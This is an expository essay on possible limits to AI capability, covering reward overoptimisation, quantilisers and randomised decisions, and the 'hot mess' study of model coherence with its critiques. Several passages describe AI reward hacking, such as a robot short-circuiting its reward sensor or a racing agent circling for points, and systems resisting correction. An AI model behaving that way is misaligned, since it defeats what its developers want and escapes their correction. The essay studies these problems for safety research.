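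They also expect that highly capable systems would resist correction once their aims diverged from their developers', so waiting for visible harm would be too late. They therefore call for a limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size of the model. (A quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions, limits optimisation in another way.)

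This is a good argument against relying on theory alone, but developers can also measure where the peak is. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's ratings revealed the peak, and the size of the proxy predicted its height. Developers could ask people to rate samples of a model's answers during training and stop when the ratings fell. That works only if people can recognise a bad answer and the harm is reversible. The proposed limit has a similar weakness, because developers who can't locate the peak don't know how early to stop. Maier and colleagues also call harmful overoptimisation a plausible default, but the theorems they cite cover only particular distributions.

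### How far a better proxy moves the peak

More data improves a proxy, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If the agent learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move a KL divergence of K from its starting policy, its gain in true value is at most

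σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values. (The full formula also allows for comparisons that are irrelevant to the question at hand.) The role of M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the agent can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of many normal draws improves only slowly as their number grows. This is the same slow growth that takes the best-looking of 100 worthless options from 2.5 to only 3.9 when there are 10,000.

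With 600 comparisons, the bound is 3.8 standard deviations above the average answer. With 300,000 it is 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the bound by about 37%. The researchers tested this pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew roughly as the square root of ln M, as predicted, although growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well. Both K and ln M limit the gain, so moving further from the starting policy helps only if there is enough data to support it. The model assumes that the agent cannot use earlier results to choose its next comparisons, although doing so might make the comparisons more informative.

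A proxy that scores better on a fixed test may still be worse to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But the verdict-only judges trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 on an Elo scale and then fell to 501. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, it peaked at 961.

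The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. Larger verdict-only judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. A more capable judge can therefore raise the peak, but accuracy on familiar examples does not guarantee this.

### Is this a cap on intelligence?

The case for a cap is that every real agent acts on estimates. An agent that calculated perfectly would still lack information about the world, and a more powerful search would give it more chances to find options it has overrated. No hardware or algorithm removes this problem completely.

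But a good Bayesian can allow for its own errors, including rare and very large ones. Suppose that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In 99% of cases the agent's estimates have small errors, with a standard deviation of 0.5, but in the other 1% the standard deviation is 10. The agent cannot tell which estimates are which. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Estimated value | Average true value |
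|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 |

An estimate of 5 is probably one of the large errors. A Bayesian agent that knows this chooses an option with an estimate of 3 instead. The agent never expects to do worse by considering another option, apart from the time and computation this takes, because it can ignore an estimate that seems implausibly high.

An agent that believed all its errors were small would expect the last option to be worth 4, but would get 0.2. The remedy therefore depends on knowing how often large errors occur, which is hard to learn from experience. After 100 estimates, the agent in this example has a 37% chance of never having made a large error. A more intelligent agent might recognise the danger by understanding how its estimates could fail, or run a small test before committing. It is most at risk when a choice is both unfamiliar and irreversible.

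The measured curves are weaker evidence for a cap than they look. The gold score, which stands for what the developer wants, can fall while the proxy score, which the system is optimised to raise, keeps rising. An AI that circles a racecourse to collect rewards is getting better at what its training rewarded, and a more capable one could pursue an equally unwanted aim in the real world. Overoptimisation limits how useful such a system is to people, but it does not stop the system from becoming more capable or more dangerous.

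## Are decisions that mix optimisation with deliberate noise more robust?

Optimising a flawed proxy too hard can backfire, so a system might do better by leaving part of each decision to chance. A bolder hypothesis is that, as a general rule, there is a point past which an agent that always takes its best-looking option would do worse than one that deliberately adds noise. The most robust agents would then not be the most optimised. People have several unrelated reasons for thinking that noise helps, but one objection could undermine them all.

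### The case against noise

Suppose an agent believes that one option is worth 10 and another is worth 6. If it takes the first with probability p and otherwise takes the second, it can expect 6 + 4p, which is never more than 10. The expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Whatever an agent believes, some definite choice is therefore at least as good as any random one, provided that randomising does not change what the options are worth.

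Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a related argument about algorithms in his 2008 essay *Worse Than Random*. If adding noise improves a method, he argues, some step of that method must have been doing worse than chance. Anyone who knows this can design a method that beats the noisy one.

His main example is a lock that opens with a code of four numbers, each with 20 possible values, which makes 160,000 codes. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will almost certainly never open it. Entering random codes takes 160,000 tries on average, but some tries repeat codes that have already failed, so there is a 37% chance of still being locked out after 160,000 tries. Going through the codes in order takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Random entry beats the first program only because the code stays the same between tries. If the code changed at random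 every second, entering 0-0-0-0 every time would be as good as any other method.

Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation of why noise can help neural networks learn. He imagines a network trained on 70 blue cards and 30 red ones that predicts a 90% chance of the next card being blue, because its training method adjusts it too much after each card. The programmer mixes random cards into the data until the prediction falls to 70%. This works, but if the cards always came as seven blues followed by three reds, the random cards could hide that pattern. Adjusting the network less after each card would correct the prediction without adding noise to the data.

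Some recent research supports this view. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average output is to feed it random inputs, and ten times the precision takes 100 times as many inputs. *Competing with sampling* introduces a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that aims to do better by studying the network's internal structure. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, ARC reports an algorithm that calculates the estimate from the network's weights and needs less computation than random sampling. The result is an average over networks with random weights, so it may not hold for trained ones.

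Yudkowsky allows two exceptions to his rule. Randomness can defeat an intelligent adversary, and it can be useful when a better calculation would take more effort than it is worth.

### Opponents who can predict a choice

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who always chooses heads will lose every round once the opponent notices. A player who chooses heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of rounds to an opponent who has worked this out. Only a player who chooses at random, with equal probability, can be sure of winning half the rounds on average.

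A rule like this, which assigns a probability to each move, is called a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player game with finitely many moves, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that secures the best average result that player can guarantee. The argument about averages does not apply here, because an opponent who can predict a definite choice will respond in a way that makes it worse.

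Players who randomise for this safety win less often than they could against weak opponents. Against someone who shows heads 60% of the time, the player who wants a match could win 60% of rounds by always showing heads, but wins only half by tossing a coin. A good player therefore randomises against strong opponents and exploits weak ones. A good player also calculates the right probabilities, so the randomness comes from optimisation rather than replacing it.

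Matching pennies limits what intelligence can achieve. A superintelligence would win only half its rounds, on average, against a person who tossed a fair coin and kept the result hidden. But few real conflicts are so evenly balanced. If one side has a move that wins 80% of the time whatever the other does, the other side cannot improve its odds by being unpredictable.

### Learning from a hostile sequence

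The same problem arises for an agent that must choose repeatedly among options whose results it cannot foresee. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, studied predictors that combine the advice of several experts, without assuming anything about how the outcomes arise. They compared a predictor's expected number of mistakes with the number made by the best single expert. The difference is the predictor's regret.

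Suppose there are 10 options and 10,000 rounds, and the agent loses a point whenever it picks a bad option. If the agent follows a deterministic rule, an adversary who knows the rule can work out each choice in advance and make only that option bad. The agent then loses a point in every round, for a total of 10,000. Since only one option is bad in each round, at least one of the 10 options was bad in no more than 1,000 rounds. Always picking that option would have lost at most 1,000 points, so the agent's regret is at least 9,000.

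Hedge, an algorithm published the same year by two of the researchers, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, limits this damage. Every option starts with a weight of 1. In each round the agent picks an option with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies the weight of every option that turned out badly by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. If N is the number of options and T the number of rounds, the expected regret is at most

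(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of learning slowly from a small η, and the second is the cost of overreacting to each round. The sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For 10 options and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, so each bad result cuts an option's weight by about 4%. The expected regret is at most 107, or about 0.01 points per round. This bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm and all the weights, as long as it cannot foresee the random draw.

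An agent that can divide its stake doesn't need to choose at random. An investor who splits a fixed stake among ten funds in proportion to the Hedge weights has the same guarantee without randomness. Noise is necessary only when the agent has to make an indivisible choice that an adversary can anticipate.

### Yudkowsky and Aaronson on the worst case

In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky applies his objection to a close relative of Hedge. The deterministic version follows the weighted majority of the experts and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. The randomised version instead follows one expert, chosen with probability proportional to weight. With 10 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, the deterministic version makes at most about 249 mistakes, while the randomised version makes at most about 143 in expectation. Yudkowsky argues that readers should distrust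 any such proof that noise helps, even if they can't find the catch.

The "at most" bounds limit only how badly each rule can do. When experts with 51% of the weight agree, the majority rule always follows them, while the random rule follows them only 51% of the time. The random rule is therefore less likely to fail when those experts are wrong, but also less likely to succeed when they are right. It has the better bound because the worst case is a sequence in which a narrow majority is repeatedly wrong. On sequences not designed to be difficult, the majority rule will usually do better.

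Scott Aaronson took the other side in this debate. *The Power of Noise* largely agrees with him and denies that the dispute is merely about words. The difference matters when, for example, a buyer must inspect a million parts, of which either none or exactly half are faulty. Checking 20 parts at random misses a faulty batch about once in a million times. Any fixed procedure that never misses one may have to check 500,001 parts. If the faults fell at random, checking 20 fixed positions would work as well on average, but a supplier who knew the positions could make sure that those parts were sound.

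The fixed check can fail even if the supplier is honest. If a machine spoils every second part and the buyer checks only odd-numbered ones, the check might find nothing. Random checking takes almost no effort and protects against patterns the buyer has not thought of. Yudkowsky could rightly reply that a buyer who had thought of this pattern would choose better positions. A perfect reasoner would need the protection less, although it too could face a supplier who had predicted its choice.

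### Trying options that look worse

Another argument for noise is that an agent has to experiment. Suppose a hospital has a drug that cures 60% of patients. A new drug has a 30% chance of curing 90% of patients and a 70% chance of curing only 30%, so on average it would cure 48%. If the hospital has 100 patients, giving all of them the old drug should cure 60. Giving the first ten the new drug, and continuing with it only if at least seven recover, should cure about 67. The first ten patients do worse on average, but their results lead to enough extra cures among the other 90 to more than make up for it.

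An agent that always takes the option with the highest immediate value would miss this gain, but the better plan contains no noise. The hospital tries the new drug because doing so has the higher expected value once the value of information is included. In the 1970s, John Gittins found a deterministic rule that no random rule can beat for a standard version of the problem, in which the options are independent and later rewards count for slightly less.

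Programmers often randomise anyway because it is simple. An ε-greedy agent takes the option that looks best in most rounds and a random one in a small fraction ε of them. With two options and ε = 0.1, it keeps taking the worse one in 5% of rounds even after it has learned which one is worse. A more careful method explores less as it learns.

Search algorithms use noise in the same way. A hill-climbing program makes small changes to a solution and keeps those that improve it, until no small change helps. It may then be stuck on a minor peak, so programmers restart it from random points. If each point has a 1% chance of leading to the highest peak, 300 restarts have a 95% chance of reaching it. Yudkowsky accepts that restarts can be surprisingly useful, but attributes their success to knowledge of the problem, since hill-climbing works only where good solutions tend to have good neighbours.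 He adds that when such a program performs badly, programmers adjust how it chooses its next step rather than look for purer noise.

Random assignment in medical trials has a stronger justification. If doctors choose who receives a drug, they may favour healthier patients. Assigning patients by coin toss prevents this. A perfect reasoner might balance the groups deliberately, but it would need to know everything that affects recovery, and other people would have to trust that it had not rigged the result. Noise here guards against the chooser's errors and bias. Using noise to limit the damage from a flawed goal relies mainly on the same idea.

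### How a quantiliser works

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser as an alternative to agents that maximise a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The agent needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each ordinary action, for example how likely a person would be to take it. The agent then makes a decision as follows:

1. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
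2. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

The guarantee follows from the last step. Discarding the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before. If h(a) is the harm that action a would do, then

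expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

This holds for every possible kind of harm, including kinds that the designers have not thought of, as long as h is never negative.

Suppose that one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, and that q = 0.01. Even if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%, the quantiliser takes one at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. A maximiser would take a disastrous action every time if one had the highest score.

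The agent pays for this safety with lower scores. If scores are normally distributed across ordinary actions, the trade-off is:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary action | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | Certain |

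Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible harm by ten but raises the score by less than the previous one did.

This guarantee depends on randomness. An agent that always took the action at the edge of the top 1% would be less ambitious than a maximiser, but if that action were disastrous, it would cause a disaster every time. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues tested on language models, offers similar protection. Picking the best of 100 random answers makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely, the same limit as for a quantiliser with q = 0.01. Best-of-100 sampling has a slightly lower average score than the quantiliser, at 2.5 standard deviations. Taylor proved that no method with the same limit on harm can score higher than a quantiliser.

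A greater loss is that the agent will rarely do anything exceptional. If people think of a brilliant plan once in a trillion attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten billion. In Ashby's terms, it adds only log₂100, or 6.6 bits, of selection to the base distribution.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The limit of 1/q applies to a single decision. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, and the agent quantilises each separately with q = 0.01, the disaster can become 10,000 times as likely. With ten actions in a row, the factor is 10²⁰. Quantilising whole plans would restore the factor of 100, but the agent's 6.6 bits of selection would then have to cover every step. MIRI lists repeated decisions as a weakness of the method.

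Quantilisers also do badly if ordinary actions often have very good or very bad consequences. If one ordinary action in 200 did serious harm, the guarantee for q = 0.01 would allow serious harm in up to half of the agent's decisions. People might accept such a base distribution because its benefits outweigh its harms, but the agent could multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

Finally, someone has to supply the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that could produce many actions but never a terrible one, and suggests training a model on human behaviour. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the model is about rare actions, for which it has the least data.

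Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilising offers a better guarantee than copying human demonstrations or fully optimising a proxy. He divided the true value of an action into the part that the proxy measures and a hidden part that the demonstrations reveal only on average. If the hidden part can be very bad but not very good, quantilising offers the best guarantee. If it can be very good but not very bad, one of the other two methods is better. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying offers any guarantee.

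He also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. An agent that fully optimised the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers, which learned to copy only the human demonstrations with the highest rewards, achieved a better true score than the optimiser on all three tasks. Compared with copying every demonstration, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two, a car that had to climb a hill and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments therefore support limiting optimisation more clearly than they support choosing at random from the highest-reward options.

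### Rewards that are sometimes corrupt

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In its example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward, so a maximiser would stay there. The paper proves that an agent can lose almost all the reward it could have earned, even if it knows some rewards are corrupt and uses Bayes' rule to allow for this.

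Their quantiliser first visits every state, such as standing in the shower or baking a cake. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If at most a fraction c of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √c, and the average loss compared with an ideal agent is at most

1 − (1 − √c)²

If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt (c = 0.001), the threshold is about 0.97. The proof assumes that good states are common enough for at least 3.2% of all states to reach this threshold. The agent therefore picks a corrupt state at most about 3% of the time. Otherwise it earns at least 0.97, so its average loss is at most about 0.06.

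Everitt and colleagues note that randomising helps because corrupt states tend to lie where the agent wants to go, as if an adversary had placed them there. If they were scattered at random, randomising would achieve nothing. It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. If one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the shower, an agent that picks a random action will nearly always end up in the shower, while a quantiliser that chooses randomly between the two states will go there only half the time.

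Better information can remove the need for noise. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes identify the true rewards if it can learn about a state without being in it. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. This fits Yudkowsky's view that knowledge works better than noise. A quantiliser is meant for cases where nobody can get that knowledge or be sure the agent would use it correctly.

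Yudkowsky's argument applies to an agent that trusts its own beliefs about harm. Such an agent would do at least as well without noise, by choosing the action it believes has the best balance of benefit and harm. But its designers may have good reason to distrust those beliefs, since a more thorough search is more likely to find actions that the agent has overrated. Noise then limits how much damage any one mistake can do. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't rule out randomising for this reason, but the reason holds only while the designers don't know where the goal is wrong.

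### When thinking is expensive

The physicist's idea of a trade-off between energy and entropy suggests another reason for choosing imperfectly. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun model a decision-maker who starts with default probabilities p₀(a) and can change them to better ones, p(a), by processing information. They measure the amount of processing by the KL divergence between the two. If β is the amount of processing that one unit of value pays for, the decision-maker should maximise

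Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)]

where U(a) is the value of action a. The first sum is the expected value of the choice, and the second is the cost of thinking.

At the best choice of probabilities, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no net gain. The quantity

U(a) − (1/β) ln[p(a)/p₀(a)]

must therefore be the same for every action. Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(βU(a))

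Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the default is to pick each with equal probability. With β = 1, the formula gives the better action a probability of 73%. After subtracting the penalty for thinking, this choice is worth 0.62, compared with 0.5 for not thinking and 0.31 for always choosing the better action. With β = 5, that probability rises to 99.3%.

The noise is what remains of the default when further thinking would use more resources than the improvement is worth. The decision-maker doesn't add it to a choice already worked out. This is Yudkowsky's second exception, and the exception shrinks as thinking takes fewer resources. It is a paradigm limit, because faster hardware or better algorithms raise β and bring the agent closer to a maximiser.

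The rule also gives little protection against a flawed goal. Suppose β = 1 and all ordinary actions are worth 0, but the agent mistakenly values one disastrous action at 20. Even if that action has a default probability of one in a million, the formula raises its probability to 99.8%. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would take it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. Two agents can therefore both seem to mix optimisation with noise but differ greatly in robustness.

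### Noise in human brains

Some sceptics of an intelligence explosion suggest that people make discoveries partly because their brains are noisy. A distracted person strays from the line of inquiry that the evidence favours and may find something nobody knew to look for, which a more orderly machine might miss. On this view, inefficiency is part of what makes human thought general.

A physical effect described in a reader's comment on *Worse Than Random* makes the idea plausible: noise can help a system detect a signal just below its threshold. For example, a detector that responds only to inputs above 1 will never respond to a signal of strength 0.9. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 added, it responds to the signal 31% of the time and almost never responds when the signal is absent. But noise helps here because the threshold is too high, and a detector with a threshold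 of 0.5 and no noise would detect the signal every time.

Noise can supply new ideas, but it cannot select the good ones, which Ashby saw as the hard part. Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution, in which mutations are random and selection determines which ones spread. Finding a one-in-4,096 option by random trial takes about 4,096 attempts, and a selection of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰. People do not generate ideas nearly fast enough to make discoveries this way. Their stray thoughts draw on memory and experience, so they are far from random.

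Noise may still help people who would otherwise keep returning to the same few ideas, much as random restarts help a hill-climbing program. That would not give brains a lasting advantage, because machines can randomise too. Language models already choose each word partly at random, and users can often adjust the amount of randomness.

### Does any of this limit intelligence?

The hypothesis is right that an agent which always takes its highest-scoring option can be fragile, but this does not imply that the most robust agents are less intelligent. Playing a mixed strategy well requires calculating the right probabilities, and exploring well requires knowing which experiments are worth running. A more capable agent could do both better, and could also recognise when to stop randomising.

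In some contests, an opponent who randomises can limit what the other side achieves, however intelligent that side becomes. A quantiliser limits what one system will do, but only because its designers chose a value of q. Anyone willing to accept more risk for more performance could lower q.

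## Do more capable systems become less coherent?

Capable systems might become erratic even if their designers don't deliberately add randomness to their decisions. A system is coherent if it acts consistently towards one goal. Someone who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it a week later is incoherent in this sense. One conjecture is that systems become less coherent as they become more intelligent. As a system gained more parts, skills and aims, it would have to devote more of its effort to keeping them from conflicting, until further growth brought no benefit.

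### How coordination costs could stop growth

A simple model shows how this could produce a cap. Suppose that a system has n parts, and that each part spends 0.1% of its time coordinating with every other part. The useful work that remains, measured in full-time parts, is about

n × (1 − n/1,000)

A system with 100 parts does the work of 90. Useful work peaks at 500 parts, which do the work of 250, and falls to zero at 1,000 parts, when coordination takes up all their time.

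Ord uses an equation of the same form to describe how an intelligence explosion might level off. One term drives growth, and a second term, negligible at first, eventually cancels it. He suggests that the second term could represent the strain of a system's growing size or complexity, which could stop growth before the system reached an optimal design. He does not estimate how likely this is or when it would happen.

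In the simple model, useful work peaks only because every part deals with every other part. Suppose instead that the parts form teams of ten, the teams form groups of ten, and so on, as in a large company. If no part deals with more than 20 others, each part spends at most 2% of its time coordinating, however large the system becomes. A larger system passes messages through more layers, and its distant parts take longer to exchange signals, but a million parts need only about six layers.

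Economists often assume that difficulty coordinating slows research without stopping it. In a model by the economist Charles Jones that Ord discusses, the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Adding researchers always helps a little in this model, but that follows from the formula economists chose, as Ord notes of such models in general. It is not evidence that difficulty coordinating could never stop growth in practice.

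### Ranking animals, people, organisations and AI models

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested the conjecture by asking people for their opinions. As Hägele, Gema and colleagues recount in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five raters then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. The instructions described coherence as pursuing a single fixed goal and not being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

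The more intelligent one group of raters considered an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. This held for living creatures (including people), organisations and AI models. At the same level of perceived intelligence, the raters judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein called the idea that greater intelligence comes with less coherence the hot mess theory of intelligence.

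The exercise recorded the opinions of a few researchers with similar backgrounds. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. They may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. A person who pursues many aims well can seem less coherent than a thermostat, which has one simple, obvious aim. Similarly, a clever animal can look aimless to an observer who does not understand what it is doing.

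### Splitting errors into a consistent and a random part

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements of AI models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The first part comes from what the model does on average, and the second from how much its attempts differ from that average. The researchers call the second part's share of the total "error-incoherence". If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error-incoherence is 0.

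In the coding tasks, each attempt either passes or fails a given test. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, the consistent part is (1 − p)² and the random part is p(1 − p). Dividing the random part by the error gives a random share of p, which is simply the pass rate:

| Pass rate | Error | Consistent part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
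| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

On a single test, a model therefore becomes more "incoherent" as it improves. Over many tests, the random share also depends on how the failures are spread. If a model passes half the time overall, its random share is 0 when it always fails the same half of the tests and 50% when it passes each test half the time.

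The measure compares only outcomes, not how the model reached them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome and consistency of method separately, since an agent might fix a fault every time but do it differently on each attempt.

### What the experiments found

The experiments, run in the summer of 2025, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench), and safety questions on topics such as being switched off. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

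The clearest result is that the random share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on every kind of task with a defined right answer. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length of reasoning. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a substantially higher random share.

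Increasing the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the random share of errors for every model except Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning therefore does not always make errors more random. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

Model size had no consistent effect on the share of errors that were random. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy MMLU questions, a smaller share of their remaining errors was random. On the hardest ones, that share stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

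Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but the consistent part of the error shrank much faster than the random part. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

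Averaging several answers reduces the variance, which is the random part of the error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while the bias, the consistent part of the error, stayed the same. If an error of 0.1 were half bias and half variance, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.05 to about 0.0016, and its share of the error from 50% to 3%.

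### A large share of a small error

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM objects that the random share is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost completely incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

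RobertM also argues that most of the results on model size count against the conjecture. For Gemma 3, the random share of errors fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. In the comments on the post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and corrected their blog summary of the study. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and the random share of its errors "inconsistent".

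They still argue that the errors of more capable models should become more random, because those models will take on longer tasks. They add that developers train models to make fewer errors, but not to make the remaining errors more consistent. This is a reasonable prediction about how future systems will fail, but it does not set a minimum on how often they will fail.

The link with length might also come from the questions. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more even if the model became no less stable. Neither critique reports new experiments, so this explanation remains untested.

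The experiments also used tasks with clear targets, such as a correct answer or a working program. Hägele and colleagues warn that the pattern could reverse if developers train a system towards the wrong target. As the system improved, its random errors and its departures from the training target could shrink towards zero. The remaining error would come from the gap between that target and what people want, and the system would consistently pursue the wrong goal.

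### Other ways to measure coherence

Larger language models appear more coherent when researchers measure coherence by preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 models on choices between pairs of outcomes. The probability of breaking this rule fell sharply as models grew, to below 1% for the largest. A utility function, which gives each outcome a single numerical value, also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. But the models only chose between described outcomes, so the results do not show that they would act consistently during a long project.

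In a test called Vending-Bench, an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a destructive loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up.

Agents can also lose track of their instructions. Many summarise earlier work to save memory, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that a summary may leave out a safety rule because the task has not yet required it.

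*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that such lapses cause most of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured. It distinguishes these lapses from failing to look for needed information and from making a bad choice despite having it. Researchers could test the prediction by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision and checking whether the model still fails. If this prevented most of the failures, incoherence would largely be a paradigm limit, caused by how current models use their memory.

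### Correcting errors along the way

One general reason to expect more randomness in longer tasks, according to Hägele and colleagues, is that small random errors accumulate unless something corrects them. Suppose each step moves an agent off course by a random amount, typically 1 unit in either direction. After 100 steps the agent is typically 10 units off course, and after 10,000 steps, 100. But if the agent also removes half of its accumulated error at each step, it typically stays within about 1.2 units of its course, however long the task.

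Averaging complete attempts is often impossible in the real world, because an agent can't undo an action and try again. It can still compare several proposals before it acts. If each proposal is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among five is right about 99.1% of the time. For a 20-step plan that fails if any step is wrong, voting at every step raises the chance of success from 12% to 84%. This takes five times as much computation, and it does not help when all the proposals make the same mistake.

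A system can also become less coherent and more capable at the same time. Suppose one system has 10 units of capability and directs 90% of it towards its goals, while another has 100 units and directs only half. The second system is less coherent, but it applies 50 units to its goals and the first applies 9. Incoherence would cap what a system can achieve only if the losses grew faster than its capability, and none of these experiments shows that. A commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more.

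## How could a law be told apart from an engineering difficulty?

If AI systems stopped improving somewhat above the human level, the cause might be a law, which would be a true cap, or only a limit of the current paradigm. The two can look the same for decades. Inventors have spent their lives trying to build impossible machines, and scientists long assumed that a kind of microscope that later earned its inventors a Nobel Prize was impossible.

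### Failed machines that revealed a law

For centuries, inventors tried to build machines that would do work forever without fuel. *The Conservation of Energy* (Bowler and Morus, 2020) describes one, a water wheel that drives a pump, which lifts the water back up to turn the wheel again. None of these machines worked. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences stopped accepting proposals for them, according to BBVA OpenMind's *The Perpetual Motion Machine*. The conservation of energy, the law that explains the failures, came about 70 years later.

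The Academy's decision was reasonable even without the law, because every kind of machine had failed. In a lecture in the early 1860s, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz showed this by going through pulleys, levers, gears, springs and steam engines. A block of four pulleys lets one worker lift a load that would otherwise take four, but the worker has to pull the rope four feet for every foot the load rises. A crossbow releases in an instant the work that the archer put in over several seconds. Firing a gun uses up the powder, so gunpowder is not an exception, even though the bullet's energy does not come from anyone's arm.

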